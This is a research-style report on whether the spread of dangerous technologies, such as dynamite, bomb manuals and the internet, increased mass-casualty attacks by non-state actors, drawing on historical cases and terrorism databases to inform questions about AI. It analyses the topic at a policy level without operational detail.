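# How the spread of dangerous technologies has affected mass-casualty attacks, and what this suggests about AI

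## What does it mean for a dangerous technology to spread, and how is its misuse counted?

Over the past century and a half, several technologies that help people kill have spread from a few specialists or governments to many users. High explosives went on open sale in the nineteenth century. Automatic rifles, the chemistry of poisons, the basic physics of nuclear weapons and strong encryption followed in the twentieth, some as goods and some only as information. This spread, which researchers call diffusion, raises the question of whether serious harm becomes more common when many more people can cause it. People now ask the same about cheap, widely available AI, and most of the long-run evidence comes from the older technologies.

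This report covers attacks by non-state actors, meaning people or groups who act without a government's authority. Here, a "mass-casualty attack" is one that kills ten or more people, and a "catastrophic attack" is one that kills thousands or more.

### Five things that can spread

When a dangerous technology spreads, any of five things may be spreading: knowledge of how it works, the materials, the skill to use it, organisations able to use it, and the idea of attacking people with it. These can spread at very different speeds.

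In the late nineteenth century, technical knowledge, materials and the idea of using them in attacks spread together. The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, describes new magazines such as *Popular Science Monthly* that explained science to a newly literate public. Hardware shops and mail-order firms sold wiring kits, chemicals and explosives to anyone, and dynamite cost 36 cents a pound in Oregon. Telegraph cables and anarchist newspapers carried news of each bombing around the world, spreading the idea of such attacks.

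Skill and organisation tend to lag behind technology, and the clearest examples are military. The United States entered the Second World War with a good fleet of long-range submarines, but their commanders had trained in peacetime to stay hidden and rely on sonar. The war required them to sink fast merchant convoys, which they had to spot through a periscope. Most kept to their old habits, and the navy relieved 30 percent of them of command in 1942. Cronin uses radar to show the importance of organisation. Germany had the better radar at the start of the war, but Britain got far more out of its own by building it into every part of its air defence.

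A bomb manual can reach a million readers in a week, but it does not teach them whatever part of bomb-making is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. So the number of people who have read the manual can be a very poor guide to the number who could carry out an attack.

### Open and closed technologies

Cronin's *Power to the People* (2020) classifies technologies by who controls access to them, a distinction quoted in *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a published exchange between Cronin and her reviewers. In a closed technological revolution, social, political or economic forces restrict access to the new technology. In an open one, members of the public are free to buy it, use it, pass it on and invent new purposes for it. Nuclear weapons, battleships and jet fighters are closed technologies. They are expensive,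 rare and hard to build, and governments guard them with secrecy and security clearances. Open technologies include dynamite, radio and the aeroplane, which came from private inventors working in sheds, attics and workshops.

A technology that a government controls can later become widely available. The Soviet Union at first guarded its AK-47 rifle so closely that it withheld the weapon from its North Korean allies during the Korean War. Within a few years of the first exports, factories in China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany were making it. The internet and satellite navigation began as American government projects, and from 1993 the government deliberately opened such technologies to commercial development.

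Cronin also lists what non-state actors look for in a weapon. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of the book, reports that they want weapons that are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable and effective. The weapons should also be useful in many settings, work as part of a cluster of technologies that magnify their effects, carry symbolic weight and lend themselves to unexpected uses. The AK-47, for example, has enough symbolic weight to appear on the flag of Mozambique. Dynamite was a tool for civil engineers until assassins made it into small bombs that one person could carry. Attackers have mostly adapted common products in this way rather than using cutting-edge technology.

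The list is plausible, but nobody has validated it empirically, and Cronin's choice of cases limits what it can predict. She chose dynamite and the AK-47 because they had an outsized effect on political violence. In her reply to the reviewers, she calls them "standout" technologies and says she did not intend a random survey. She does have some comparison cases, since she asks why rival explosives such as guncotton and gelignite failed to catch on as dynamite did. But she does not count the products that had most of the ten traits and that attackers ignored, and there could be many. Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers, objects that almost all of the traits also make a technology good for ordinary, beneficial use. A mobile phone has most of them. The list therefore seems more useful for explaining why attackers prefer one weapon to another than for predicting whether a new product will lead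 to more attacks.

### An accounting formula

For the forecasting question it helps to split the number of attacks into three factors:

attacks per year = people with access × yearly share who try × chance that an attempt succeeds

This is true by definition and is useful for showing which quantity an argument depends on. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose 10,000 specialists can use a weapon, 1 in 100,000 of them tries to each year, and one attempt in ten succeeds. That gives 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. Now suppose the technology spreads to ten million people who are just as inclined to attack but much less competent, so only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. There would then be one attack a year, a hundredfold increase, because the number of people with access grew a thousandfold while the success rate fell tenfold.

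| Invented case | People with access | Share who try each year | Chance of success | Attempts per year | Successful attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mass access, same inclination | 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| Mass access, users 100 times less inclined | 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Mass access, users 10 times more inclined | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

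The last two rows differ only in how inclined the users are to attack, which changes the result from one attack a century to ten a year. When users are less inclined to attack, the spread of the technology adds only as many attacks as the specialists were already causing.

The general public could be more or less likely than specialists to misuse a technology. Specialists often have employers, colleagues and careers to lose, and some have passed background checks, so the public might be the more dangerous group. But when access is difficult, the people who make the effort to get it will include some who want it for an attack. Their share of users may fall once access is easy, because most new users want the technology for other purposes. The formula does not show which effect is larger.

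Misuse can also be counted per year or per person with access, and the two rates can move in opposite directions. Between the first two rows of the table, attacks per year rise a hundredfold, while the annual rate per person with access falls from one in a million to one in ten million. Both figures are accurate, so someone could quote the rise to alarm the public or the fall to reassure it. The yearly total is what matters to potential victims, but the rate per person is more useful for predicting what happens when the number of users grows again.

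*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) similarly calculates how long a civilisation can last if biotechnology gives thousands or millions of individuals the power to end it. The model has two parameters, one for how lethal the civilisation's biotechnology is and one for its "psychosociology", roughly the readiness of its members to use it.

*Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) also considers people's readiness to use such weapons, through a thought experiment. In world A, nearly every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it. The article argues that the people matter at least as much as the technology, which on its own would make world B look safer. The formula supports this, because if nobody in world A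 would ever use the weapons, the yearly share who try is zero, and so is the product.

Most attacks take several steps, and an attacker has to complete all of them to succeed. In another invented example, an expert has a 90 percent chance of completing each step and a novice has a 50 percent chance. With ten steps, the expert succeeds about 35 percent of the time and the novice about once in a thousand attempts. With three steps, the figures are 73 percent and 12.5 percent. The expert's advantage shrinks from more than 350 to 1 to about 6 to 1, and at that ratio the novices' greater numbers start to make up for their lower chance of success.

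*Who Should We Fear More*, a modelling paper on biological risks, reaches the same conclusion in a more general form. It assumes that a few actors are very powerful and a great many are weak. When a release takes many steps, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, despite the greater number of weak ones. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. The model treats the steps as independent, which may not hold in real attacks, since someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next.

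Some steps are also harder than others. If most would-be attackers fail at one step, a technology that makes all the others easier will barely change the number of successful attacks. Much of the disagreement about individual technologies is about which step stops most attackers and whether what spread made that step easier.

### Frequency and severity

The formula counts attacks, but attacks vary enormously in how many people they harm. Half of the attacks recorded in the US National Counterterrorism Center's *2009 Report on Terrorism* (2010) killed nobody. A newer American database covers targeted violence as well as terrorism. START's *June News* reports that it contains 2,976 such crimes for 2023 to 2025, of which 781 injured or killed someone. All the crimes together caused 491 deaths, about one for every six crimes.

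The frequency and severity of attacks can move in opposite directions. If one attack that kills thirty people replaces ten attacks that kill two each, the number of attacks falls by 90 percent but deaths rise by half. Any claim that a technology made terrorism "worse" has to specify whether it means frequency or severity. Severity is harder to measure because attack sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large attacks are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict. A single attack can therefore change the average for a decade.

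### The databases

Most statistics on the subject come from a handful of databases that researchers compile largely from news reports. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains the most widely used one, the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which has more than 200,000 records of attacks since 1970. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) defines terrorism as illegal violence, carried out or threatened, that a non-state actor uses to frighten or coerce people in pursuit of a wider goal. To be included in the database, an incident must be intentional, involve violence or the threat of it, and be committed by someone other than a state. It must also meet at least two of three further criteria: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; it is intended to coerce, intimidate or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims; and it falls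 outside legitimate warfare.

Several of the detailed rules affect any count of mass-casualty attacks:

- A massacre with a purely personal motive and no wider message fails two of the three tests, so the GTD leaves out many mass shootings.
- Plots count only if the attackers were "out the door" and on their way. A bomb that fails to explode is in the data. A cell that the police arrest while it is still buying chemicals is not.
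- Four truck bombs that explode at the same moment in different parts of a city make four incidents. If each killed six people, a search for attacks with ten or more deaths would miss all 24, unless the analyst used a separate field that links coordinated attacks.
- The death toll includes attackers who died, as Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* points out, so a suicide bombing with nine victims reaches a threshold of ten.

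Comparisons over time are harder still, because the way the data were collected changed. The records for 1970 to 1997 began as index cards at Pinkerton, a private security agency, and the cards for 1993 went missing before START received the archive. START could find sources for only about 15 percent of that year's estimated attacks, so it leaves the year out. Staff collected the data for 1998 to 2007 after the fact, when some news sources were no longer available. In 2012 START took over all the collection, using automated searches of news articles, and the recorded number of attacks jumped. START attributes part of that jump to better collection, and warns that changes in the level of attacks around January 1998, April 2008 and January 2012 may partly reflect how the data were collected.

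The GTD is also more likely to miss attacks that were remote, unsuccessful or less deadly, according to Our World in Data, which advises caution about early trends outside Western Europe and North America. Reporters are least likely to overlook large attacks, so counts of mass-casualty attacks are probably more reliable than counts of all attacks. Better coverage adds small incidents, which can make the average attack look less deadly even if the attacks themselves haven't changed.

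The main older alternative is a chronology that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began after the 1972 attacks at the Munich Olympics and Lod Airport. According to RAND's *Database Scope*, the entries for 1968 to 1997 cover only international attacks, in which the attackers were foreigners or had to cross a border. RAND and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism then built a successor, RAND-MIPT, which added domestic attacks from 1998. In *Introducing the Global Terrorism Database*, LaFree and Dugan cite earlier research in which domestic incidents greatly outnumber international ones, so the older RAND figures leave out most terrorism.

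In 1998, RAND widened its scope and the GTD switched to collecting data after the fact. The first change raises RAND's count that year and the second lowers the GTD's, regardless of any change in terrorist activity. Even databases with nominally the same scope disagree. Johnston's Archive, a personal compilation, lists 300 international incidents for 1970 by the US State Department's count and 215 by RAND's.

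RAND stopped collecting data in 2009, and the GTD ends in 2020 because START lost its funding partway through the data for 2021, according to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Neither database covers the years since AI chatbots reached the general public. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) uses a commercial database, Dragonfly's TerrorismTracker, with records from January 2007. ITERATE, which includes only international attacks, covers 1968 to 2024, according to Vinyard Software's *Research Projects Using Vinyard Products*. Joining either of these to the end of the GTD would produce a longer but misleading series, and START advises against comparing its figures with other sources.

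At the other end, nothing systematic reaches back before 1968. Cronin had to assemble her own data to study dynamite bombings.

All of these databases record attacks, the left-hand side of the formula, and some failed attempts. None of them counts the people who had access and did nothing, and most of those who gave up or were caught early are missing too. This gap matters more for studying diffusion than any of the breaks. A low number of attacks could mean that few people tried or that many tried but couldn't carry one out, and the attack records alone are not enough to tell which.

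## Did dynamite make attacks more frequent or deadlier?

Alfred Nobel, a Swedish chemist, patented dynamite in 1867 as a tool for mining and building. Until then, blasting crews had to choose between gunpowder, which was weak, and nitroglycerine, which was powerful but liable to explode by accident. Dynamite was a stabilised form of nitroglycerine, and Cronin describes it as the first high explosive that people could detonate safely. It also let attackers do serious damage with a bomb small enough to carry by hand and less likely to kill its maker before the attack.

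Armies showed little interest in dynamite because they wanted explosives for long-range artillery and found it too shattering and unstable, Law and colleagues report. Mines and railways bought it eagerly, and governments hesitated to restrict a product those industries relied on. Nobel tried to keep control through patents and his own factories around the world, but competitors copied him, and as many as 125 varieties came onto the market.

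### The lag before the attacks

The first famous killing came in 1881, fourteen years after the patent, when the People's Will, a Russian revolutionary group, assassinated Tsar Alexander II with hand-thrown bombs. The bombs were still crude. They were reliable only within about a metre, so the throwers had almost no chance of escaping death or capture, according to a history of the Russian movement quoted in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (Jensen, 2009).

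The Fenians, Irish nationalists with a base in the United States, began bombing British cities the same year. Whelehan (2012), in *The Dynamiters*, calls theirs the first urban bombing campaign. According to The Irish Story's *One skilled scientist is worth an army*, they combined explosives with timers, so a bomber could leave before the bomb went off. Their targets included Scotland Yard, the Tower of London and London Bridge. Supporters raised hundreds of thousands of dollars, but History Ireland's *Dynamite Campaign* judges the result a disaster for the bombers. The police stopped many of the attacks, eighteen men went to prison and three died.

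Anarchist bombing in Europe peaked later still, in the early 1890s, about 25 years after the patent. In the United States, the worst years were 1914 to 1920.

Dynamite was on sale for most of this time, so something else must explain the delay. One candidate is "propaganda of the deed", the belief that a violent act could rouse the public better than a pamphlet. Cronin traces it to an Italian revolutionary writing in 1857, ten years before dynamite was patented, but later writers popularised it. Another candidate is grievance; *No one is safe*, a book chapter on the 1890s, describes how radical magazines in France reached a generation of young men left unemployed by recession. Ravachol, the most notorious French bomber, came from this group and inspired others to copy him.

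The Fenians had a more political reason. British Prime Minister William Gladstone had openly linked his Irish reforms of the late 1860s to an earlier act of violence. *The Fenian Dynamite Campaign and the Irish American Impetus for Dynamite Terror* argues that this could have encouraged the Fenians to believe that violence worked.

Some of the lag was probably the time it took for factories and practical experience with dynamite to spread. But different movements used it at different times, and the timing seems to fit each movement's politics better than it fits the availability of explosives.

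### How deadly were the bombs?

Anarchist attacks were less deadly than their reputation suggests. Jensen (2009) counts at least 160 people killed and about 500 injured in anarchist attacks outside Russia between 1880 and 1914. Jensen's later count, in *Anarchist Terrorism and Global Diasporas, 1878–1914* (2015), is more than 220 dead and over 750 injured, but it starts two years earlier and includes attacks only alleged to be by anarchists. Either way, the toll comes to five or six deaths a year across all affected countries except Russia. Dynamite's share was smaller, since the 2009 count covers guns and daggers as well as bombs.

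Cronin writes that the anarchist wave killed or injured thousands of civilians. That is true only with Russia included.

Dynamite was also a poor weapon for assassination. Anarchists or former anarchists killed seven monarchs, heads of state and heads of government between 1894 and 1912, and Jensen finds that daggers and pistols suited this purpose better than bombs. Bombs were more dangerous to bystanders. In 1906, an anarchist attacked King Alfonso XIII of Spain with a bomb that killed people around him but not the king.

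Bombs made more difference when the attacker wanted to kill a crowd. The table below compares some of the best-known bombings with one from before dynamite. The figures for Chicago are from the Star Tribune's *America has lived through an 'age of terror' before*, and those for Barcelona are from an article in Overland; the rest are from Jensen.

| Year | Attack | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
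| 1858 | Felice Orsini's attempt on Napoleon III, Paris | 8 | 142 |
| 1886 | Haymarket Square, Chicago | at least 11, some in the gun battle that followed | many |
| 1893 | French parliament, Paris | 0 | few |
| 1893 | Liceu opera house, Barcelona | 20 | 50 |
| 1920 | Wall Street, New York | 33 | over 200 |
| 1921 | Diana Theatre, Milan | 21 | 172 |

Orsini's attack, nine years before Nobel's patent, injured more people than the one in Barcelona. Orsini was trying to kill an emperor, but his bombs also hit bystanders. The Barcelona bomber used hand-thrown bombs of Orsini's design and meant to kill the audience. So part of the rise in deaths came from a change in whom attackers were willing to kill. Jensen says anarchists started the random mass killing of civilians, first in Spain.

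The Wall Street bomb of September 1920 was the deadliest anarchist attack anywhere. Jensen counts 33 dead and over 200 injured; Hammes gives 30 dead and over 300 wounded. Several historians suspect Mario Buda, a follower of the Italian anarchist Luigi Galleani, but nobody has proved it. Between July 1914 and that day, anarchist explosives killed 52 to 62 people in the United States, eight of them anarchists whose own bombs went off early. One bomb therefore caused more than half of the deaths in a six-year campaign that also included thirty parcel bombs posted to officials and judges, and near-simultaneous explosions in seven cities.

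The Wall Street bombing is a useful guide to how deadly a dynamite attack could be, because the conditions favoured the attacker. The bomb was large, the street was crowded, and radicals had already had half a century to learn how to use dynamite. It still fell far short of a catastrophic attack. Much larger bombs, made from fertiliser and carried in vehicles, came later.

The evidence on frequency is weaker, because no one has a comparable count of attacks from before 1867. Dynamite surely increased the number of bombings, but it is harder to say whether it increased political violence as a whole, because some bombers would otherwise have used a pistol. Large-scale terrorism also did not depend on dynamite. Law and colleagues point out that the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century was waged by the Ku Klux Klan and other white supremacists after the American Civil War. Lynching,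 one of the campaign's main methods, needed no new technology.

### Did supply cause the attacks?

The best evidence that access to dynamite mattered comes from where bombings took place. According to Hammes, Cronin collected reports of 1,291 bombings and found that the vast majority occurred within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Hammes concludes that attacks followed the spread of production.

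This is less precise than it sounds. A circle with a radius of 150 miles covers about 70,000 square miles, which is larger than England, so a few factories would put most of an industrial country inside the zone. Manufacturers also had good reason to build near mines, railways and ports, which were places with large workforces, bitter strikes, radical newspapers and prominent targets. These places also had more reporters, so a bombing there was more likely to be recorded.

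The share of bombings near factories has to be compared with the share we would expect if the factories had no effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of bombings fell within 150 miles of a factory. This would not be evidence of an effect if 90 percent of city-dwellers also lived there. But if only half of them did, bombings would have been nine times as common per city-dweller inside the zone as outside it, which would be hard to dismiss.

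Comparing the dates of factory openings and bombings would help more. If bombings rose in a district soon after a factory opened, but not in similar districts without one, the supply of dynamite would be the likely cause. Cronin has put her data online, so other researchers could try this. Without such a comparison, the 150-mile figure fits about equally well with factories supplying the attackers or with industrial regions producing both factories and attackers.

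The simple supply explanation doesn't fit the Fenians particularly well. A faction in New York ran their campaign against targets across the Atlantic, and Whelehan describes the bombs as homemade. Homemade bombs can contain factory dynamite, so the attackers may still have used commercial supplies. But the distance from a target to the nearest factory is a poor guide to where they got their materials.

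### Russia after 1905

Russia is a better test, because political conditions there changed suddenly more than twenty years after revolutionaries started using dynamite. According to Jensen, Russia had no anarchist terrorism before the revolution of 1905. Then central authority partly collapsed, and both anarchists and the Socialist Revolutionaries, a rival radical party, began killing on a scale no other country had seen. Political murders reached 4,000 in 1906 and 1907 alone. Jensen cites the historian Anna Geifman's estimate that terrorists killed or wounded 17,000 people in Russia between 1901 and 1916, the majority of whom she attributes to anarchists.

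Geifman's count for Russia comes to about 1,060 casualties a year, while Jensen's two counts for the rest of the world come to between 19 and 26. These counts are not directly comparable because Geifman includes every kind of terrorist and Jensen only anarchists. But if anarchists caused just over half of the Russian casualties, Russia's annual figure would still be at least twenty times that of all other countries combined.

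The Russian numbers are also uncertain. Geifman's estimates imply at least 2,000 anarchist killings in 1906 and 1907, whereas Jensen's 2015 article says only that the worldwide death toll, including Russia, may be over 1,000. Even by Jensen's lower figure, anarchists killed roughly 780 people in Russia in about a decade, compared with 220 elsewhere in 37 years.

Dynamite can't explain a jump of that size, because it was not new. Of the factors in the formula for counting attacks, the share of people who tried seems to have changed most. The chance of success must have risen too, because the police were overwhelmed. A failing state also loses control of its armouries and borders, so weapons of all kinds probably became easier to get. We therefore can't fully separate the effects of political breakdown from those of easier access, though the breakdown came first.

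Barcelona went through something similar after the First World War. From 1919 to 1923, gunmen working for employers and the authorities fought gunmen from the anarchist labour movement, and by one estimate they murdered more than 700 people. Jensen presumes anarchists committed about half of the murders. That would be some 350 deaths in one city in five years, more than either of Jensen's totals for all countries outside Russia before 1914. Both sides threw bombs, but gunmen did much of the killing.

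### Explosives laws, police and trade unions

If the supply of dynamite drove the attacks, restricting it should have reduced them. According to Hammes's summary of Cronin's account, regulation reduced the number of dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while bombings continued in the United States, which failed to regulate dynamite.

Britain passed a law against the criminal use of explosives in April 1883, during the Fenian campaign. Germany followed in 1884, Austria in 1885 and Belgium in 1886. The 1890s were far more violent than the 1880s, which seems to count against Cronin, but countries with early laws mostly had a quieter decade, as Cronin's view predicts. The anarchist bombings of the mid-1890s that Jensen lists took place in France, Belgium, Spain, Portugal and Italy, and of these only Belgium is among the four countries above.

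The later laws fit her view less well. France, Spain and Italy all passed measures against anarchist violence between 1892 and 1896, with heavy penalties for misusing explosives. Bombing died down in France and anarchist terrorism faded in Italy after 1900, but in Spain it continued for decades. Since all three countries had such laws, something else must explain the difference.

Jensen describes laws that punished criminal use of dynamite, incitement and membership in anarchist groups. These penalties work mainly by deterring or imprisoning people, and they leave ordinary customers' access to dynamite much the same. A licensing system for buyers would better test whether restricting access works.

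Jensen explains the level of anarchist violence mainly by politics. In the 1890s, the Italian government answered anarchist attacks with harsh repression, which created martyrs and led to revenge, ending in the murder of King Umberto in 1900. Giovanni Giolitti, who dominated Italian politics afterwards, allowed strikes and let unions grow, which gave angry workers an alternative to anarchism. He also played down the attacks. After an attempt on the king's life in 1912, he avoided calling the gunman an anarchist and kept the man's picture out of most newspapers. Britain, which largely escaped anarchist terrorism, had more than twice as many union members as Germany by 1900.

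France followed a similar course. Bookforum's *The Dynamite Club*, a review of a history of the Paris bombings, reports that the cycle of violence ended when the government turned from executions to amnesties. Attacks continued in Spain, where the government tortured prisoners and used military courts, and unions stayed weak.

Policing helped in some places. British detectives in the Special Branch, a unit that dated from the Fenian campaign, prevented several anarchist bombings. Italy sent officers to recruit informers in emigrant communities from New York to Buenos Aires, and its police found bombs near a railway line before the king's train was due to pass. But in Barcelona, the informer Joan Rull took police money to help find bombs and planted some of them himself. Jensen concludes that policing alone was not the main reason for the decline.

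Jensen persuasively explains why Spain differed from Italy. But the explanation rests on a handful of countries, which differed in so many ways that no one can isolate the effect of unions, newspaper coverage, or explosives laws. Jensen also gives the laws some credit, saying that Britain's explosives legislation and the Special Branch together helped it deal with the anarchists later.

The American comparison has the same problem. The United States had weak controls on explosives, but it also had no national detective bureau for most of this period, and local police forces rarely shared information. When an Italian immigrant from Paterson, New Jersey, sailed home to kill King Umberto, the town's police chief, who spoke no Italian, told reporters that no anarchists lived there, although Paterson was one of the country's main anarchist centres. Congress responded to the anarchist threat with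 laws to exclude and deport anarchists, but these laws did not restrict dynamite.

The number of American bombings is unclear. Hammes gives a total of 216 bombings by anarchists and trade unionists between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. But Hammes also cites a *New York Times* report of one bombing a month in Chicago alone by 1908. Either many of the Chicago bombers had other motives, or the total is too low.

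The violence eventually ended. Jensen dates the decline to the mid-1920s, when prosperity and stability returned to much of the world and dictatorships in Russia, Italy and Spain crushed their anarchist movements. Hammes says American bombings stopped once the country dealt with their social causes. If Hammes is right, the United States ended the bombings without the regulation that Cronin recommends, although stricter controls might have saved lives in earlier decades.

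## Did home-made explosives, bomb manuals and the internet make bombings worse?

Dynamite spread as a factory product that people bought or stole. From the 1970s, the main thing to spread was instructions, in books and later on web pages, for making bombs from ordinary goods. Bomb manuals are therefore the nearest precedent for a chatbot that explains things.

### From *The Anarchist Cookbook* to *Inspire*

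*The Anarchist Cookbook*, which William Powell wrote as a teenager, came out in 1971 and sold around two million copies. It belonged to a much older tradition of popular weapons manuals, whose history Ann Larabee traces in *The Wrong Hands* (2015). According to Law and colleagues, Larabee shows how inventions meant to benefit people reached violent readers through openly published handbooks, then concentrates on what this meant for free speech.

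After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Congress asked how easy it was to find bomb-making instructions. The US Department of Justice (1997) found at least 50 publications containing them in the Library of Congress. Some came from underground presses, but others were ordinary manuals for road-builders, miners and farmers, including one from 1918. One website offered more than 110 texts, some apparently adapted from printed manuals. The internet made instructions free, quick and private to obtain, but anyone with access to a good library could already get much of the content. The internet therefore added less to a bomber's chance of success (its "uplift") than the volume of material suggests.

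Many of the instructions were also flawed. Levenson notes in *Ideology Alone is Not Enough* that the printed manuals often contained errors or put ideology ahead of technical accuracy. Readers had to fill the gaps themselves, and the successful attackers often combined several ways of learning. In August 1996, a member of an online discussion group complained that following a posted recipe had nearly blown their arms off.

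In 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language online magazine for sympathisers without training or contacts. It carried an article on making a bomb in an ordinary kitchen. *Investigating Terrorist Use of Improvised Explosive Devices in the United States* (Benda and Doctor, 2025) says the article made one type of device especially popular with violent extremists. In April 2013, two brothers who had learned from it set off two bombs near the finish of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 250.

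The Boston Marathon bombing is probably the best evidence that amateurs can build a working bomb from published instructions. But federal prosecutors argued in a 2014 court filing that the brothers would have struggled to build the devices without training or help, though nobody has identified a helper. The bombing killed three people, well short of a mass-casualty attack, but it injured so many that the death toll could easily have been higher.

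### What bombers took from the manuals

Police often find manuals in bombers' homes, but owning a manual doesn't prove that a bomber used it. Walter Leroy Moody, who murdered a federal judge and a lawyer with bombs, had a copy of the *Cookbook*. Investigators of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing found that people connected with the attack had manuals copied from American books. In both cases, the US Department of Justice could only infer that the bombers had consulted the manuals.

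Other cases show more clearly that some bombers followed published instructions, and that a family magazine could serve them as well as an underground publication. A bombing suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted copying the device from a *Reader's Digest* article about the hunt for the judge's killer. In Oklahoma in 1995, the FBI arrested three people who were working from a manual and wanted to destroy the offices of a civil rights organisation.

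We can't tell from these cases how many readers never acted on what they read. If 1,000 bombers had used the *Cookbook* (an invented number, and probably too high), they would be one in every 2,000 buyers.

In 30 bombings and four attempts between 1985 and June 1996, investigators from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that regulates explosives, recovered bomb-making literature that suspects had got online. The FBI recorded about 20,500 bombings and attempts from 1985 to 1995, so roughly one in 600 was known to involve the internet. This is surely an undercount because many bombings go unsolved, and most of the period came before the web. The Justice Department expected manuals to keep playing a significant role, but said it had "no empirical data" on how much of the recent rise in bombings they had caused.

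### American bombings since the 1970s

A long series of American bombing figures has to combine data from the FBI and ATF. The Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Bombing incidents known to police* gives the FBI's figures for 1973 to 1995, and the FBI's *1999 Bombing Incidents General Information Bulletin 99-1* (2003) gives the last FBI figure used here. The ATF figures start with its United States Bomb Data Center's figures for 2004 to 2006 and end with those in ATF's *2025 Explosives Incident Report (EIR)*.

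| Year | Source | All bombings and attempts, including fire bombs | Explosive bombings that went off | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | FBI | 1,955 | 742 | 22 |
| 1975 | FBI | 2,074 | 1,088 | 69 |
| 1983 | FBI | 687 | 442 | 12 |
| 1989 | FBI | 1,208 | 641 | 11 |
| 1994 | FBI | 3,163 | 1,916 | 31 |
| 1995 | FBI | 2,577 | 1,562 | 193 |
| 1999 | FBI | 1,797 | about 1,000 (estimate) | 9 |
| 2004 | ATF | 1,069 | 655 | 21 |
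| 2006 | ATF | 746 | 476 | 5 |
| 2016 | ATF | – | 439 | 9, accidents included |
| 2025 | ATF | – | 254 | 38, accidents included |

The definitions changed several times. A new FBI office took over the collection in 1988. From 1990, the FBI began including hoax devices, accidental explosions and recovered devices in its tables. In 2004 the Attorney General ordered the Justice Department to merge its databases into one, to which state and local agencies report voluntarily. The choice of agency matters as much as the year. For 1989, the FBI counted 641 explosive bombings that went off, while ATF counted 1,065. Trends within one agency's figures are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between the two.

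The FBI's count of bombings fell by two-thirds between 1975 and 1983, while the *Cookbook* remained in print, and then more than quadrupled by 1994. The changes of 1988 and 1990 account for some of this rise, but the biggest jump, from 1,582 incidents to 2,499, came in 1991, after both. Printed manuals and early online forums may have contributed. But few American households had internet access in 1994, and bombings fell as access spread to most of the country over the following years. The FBI's count fell by 43 percent between 1994 and 1999, and ATF's count of explosive bombings fell by 61 percent between 2004 and 2025. The 2025 figure also includes incidents that officials found in news reports, which should have raised it.

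Many of the bombings during the 1990s peak were petty. In 1995, 846 of the 1,979 incidents involving explosives hit mailboxes or other private property, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics. Damage to such targets, including damage from fire bombs, averaged about $84 per incident. In ATF's figures for 1985 to 1989, 3,065 incidents had a known motive, which was vandalism in 1,448 cases, revenge in 1,043 and protest in 114. If manuals increased the number of bombings in these years, the extra ones may mostly have been teenagers blowing up mailboxes, who sometimes injured themselves. In August 1996, two Massachusetts boys aged 11 and 14 were badly burned while trying out instructions from the internet.

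Deaths also did not rise steadily as instructions spread. In FBI figures, bombings killed an average of 32 people a year in 1973–1979 and 19 a year in the 1980s. The average for 1990–1995 was 59, or 31 without the Oklahoma City bombing, and for 1997–1999 it was 14. ATF figures for criminal bombings also fell, from 35 deaths a year in 1985–1989 to about ten in 2004–2006.

The recent record on deaths is less clear because ATF's annual reports combine bombings with accidents. Counting both, deaths averaged 72 a year in the late 1980s and 32 a year in 2021 to 2025. But they were lower in 2015 to 2017, at 8, 9 and 17, according to ATF's *2017 Explosives Incident Report (EIR)*. Accidents, fuller reporting or deadlier bombs could explain the rise since then. ATF's totals for the same year also differ between reports. Its *U.S. Bomb Data Center (USBDC)* (2014) gives 31 deaths for 2013, while the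 2017 report gives 81.

Two details in the ATF data help explain why free instructions had so little visible effect. First, from 2004 to 2006, bombs that exploded before anyone had placed them killed 17 people, while explosive bombs that went off as intended killed 11. Most of the 17 were presumably the bombs' makers or people close to them, so reading about explosives evidently did not give people all the tacit knowledge needed to handle them. Second, most bombers do not make their own explosive. Of 1,076 main charges that ATF recorded in explosions from 2021 to 2025, 362 were fireworks and only 86 were home-made, although investigators could not identify 415.

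We can't tell from national totals whether bombings would have fallen faster without the internet. But the totals show that any increase it caused was smaller than the decrease from other causes.

Terrorist plots are a small part of these totals and may follow a different trend. Benda and Doctor collected 110 cases from 2009 to 2024 in which federal prosecutors charged someone over a terrorist bomb plot or attack in the United States. The yearly number peaked at 16 in 2024, up from two in 2022. The most common motive in 2024 was hostility to government and other institutions, whereas jihadists had dominated earlier. A change in who wanted to attack therefore explains the rise at least as well as easier access to instructions. The authorities foiled 80 percent of the plots before the attack began, another 9 percent failed, and about 11 percent succeeded.

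### Large vehicle bombs

The deadliest home-made bombs have been too big for a person to carry. In August 1970, a year before the *Cookbook* appeared, four young opponents of the Vietnam War left a van bomb outside a University of Wisconsin building in Madison that housed an army research centre. It went off at night and killed one researcher. In October 1983, a suicide bomber from a movement with Iranian support drove a truck bomb into the US Marine barracks in Beirut and killed 241 American servicemen. *History of High-Profile Bombing Attacks* (2018), an appendix to a National Academies study of explosive precursors, lists the Beirut bomb as one of the two largest among some forty attacks and plots.

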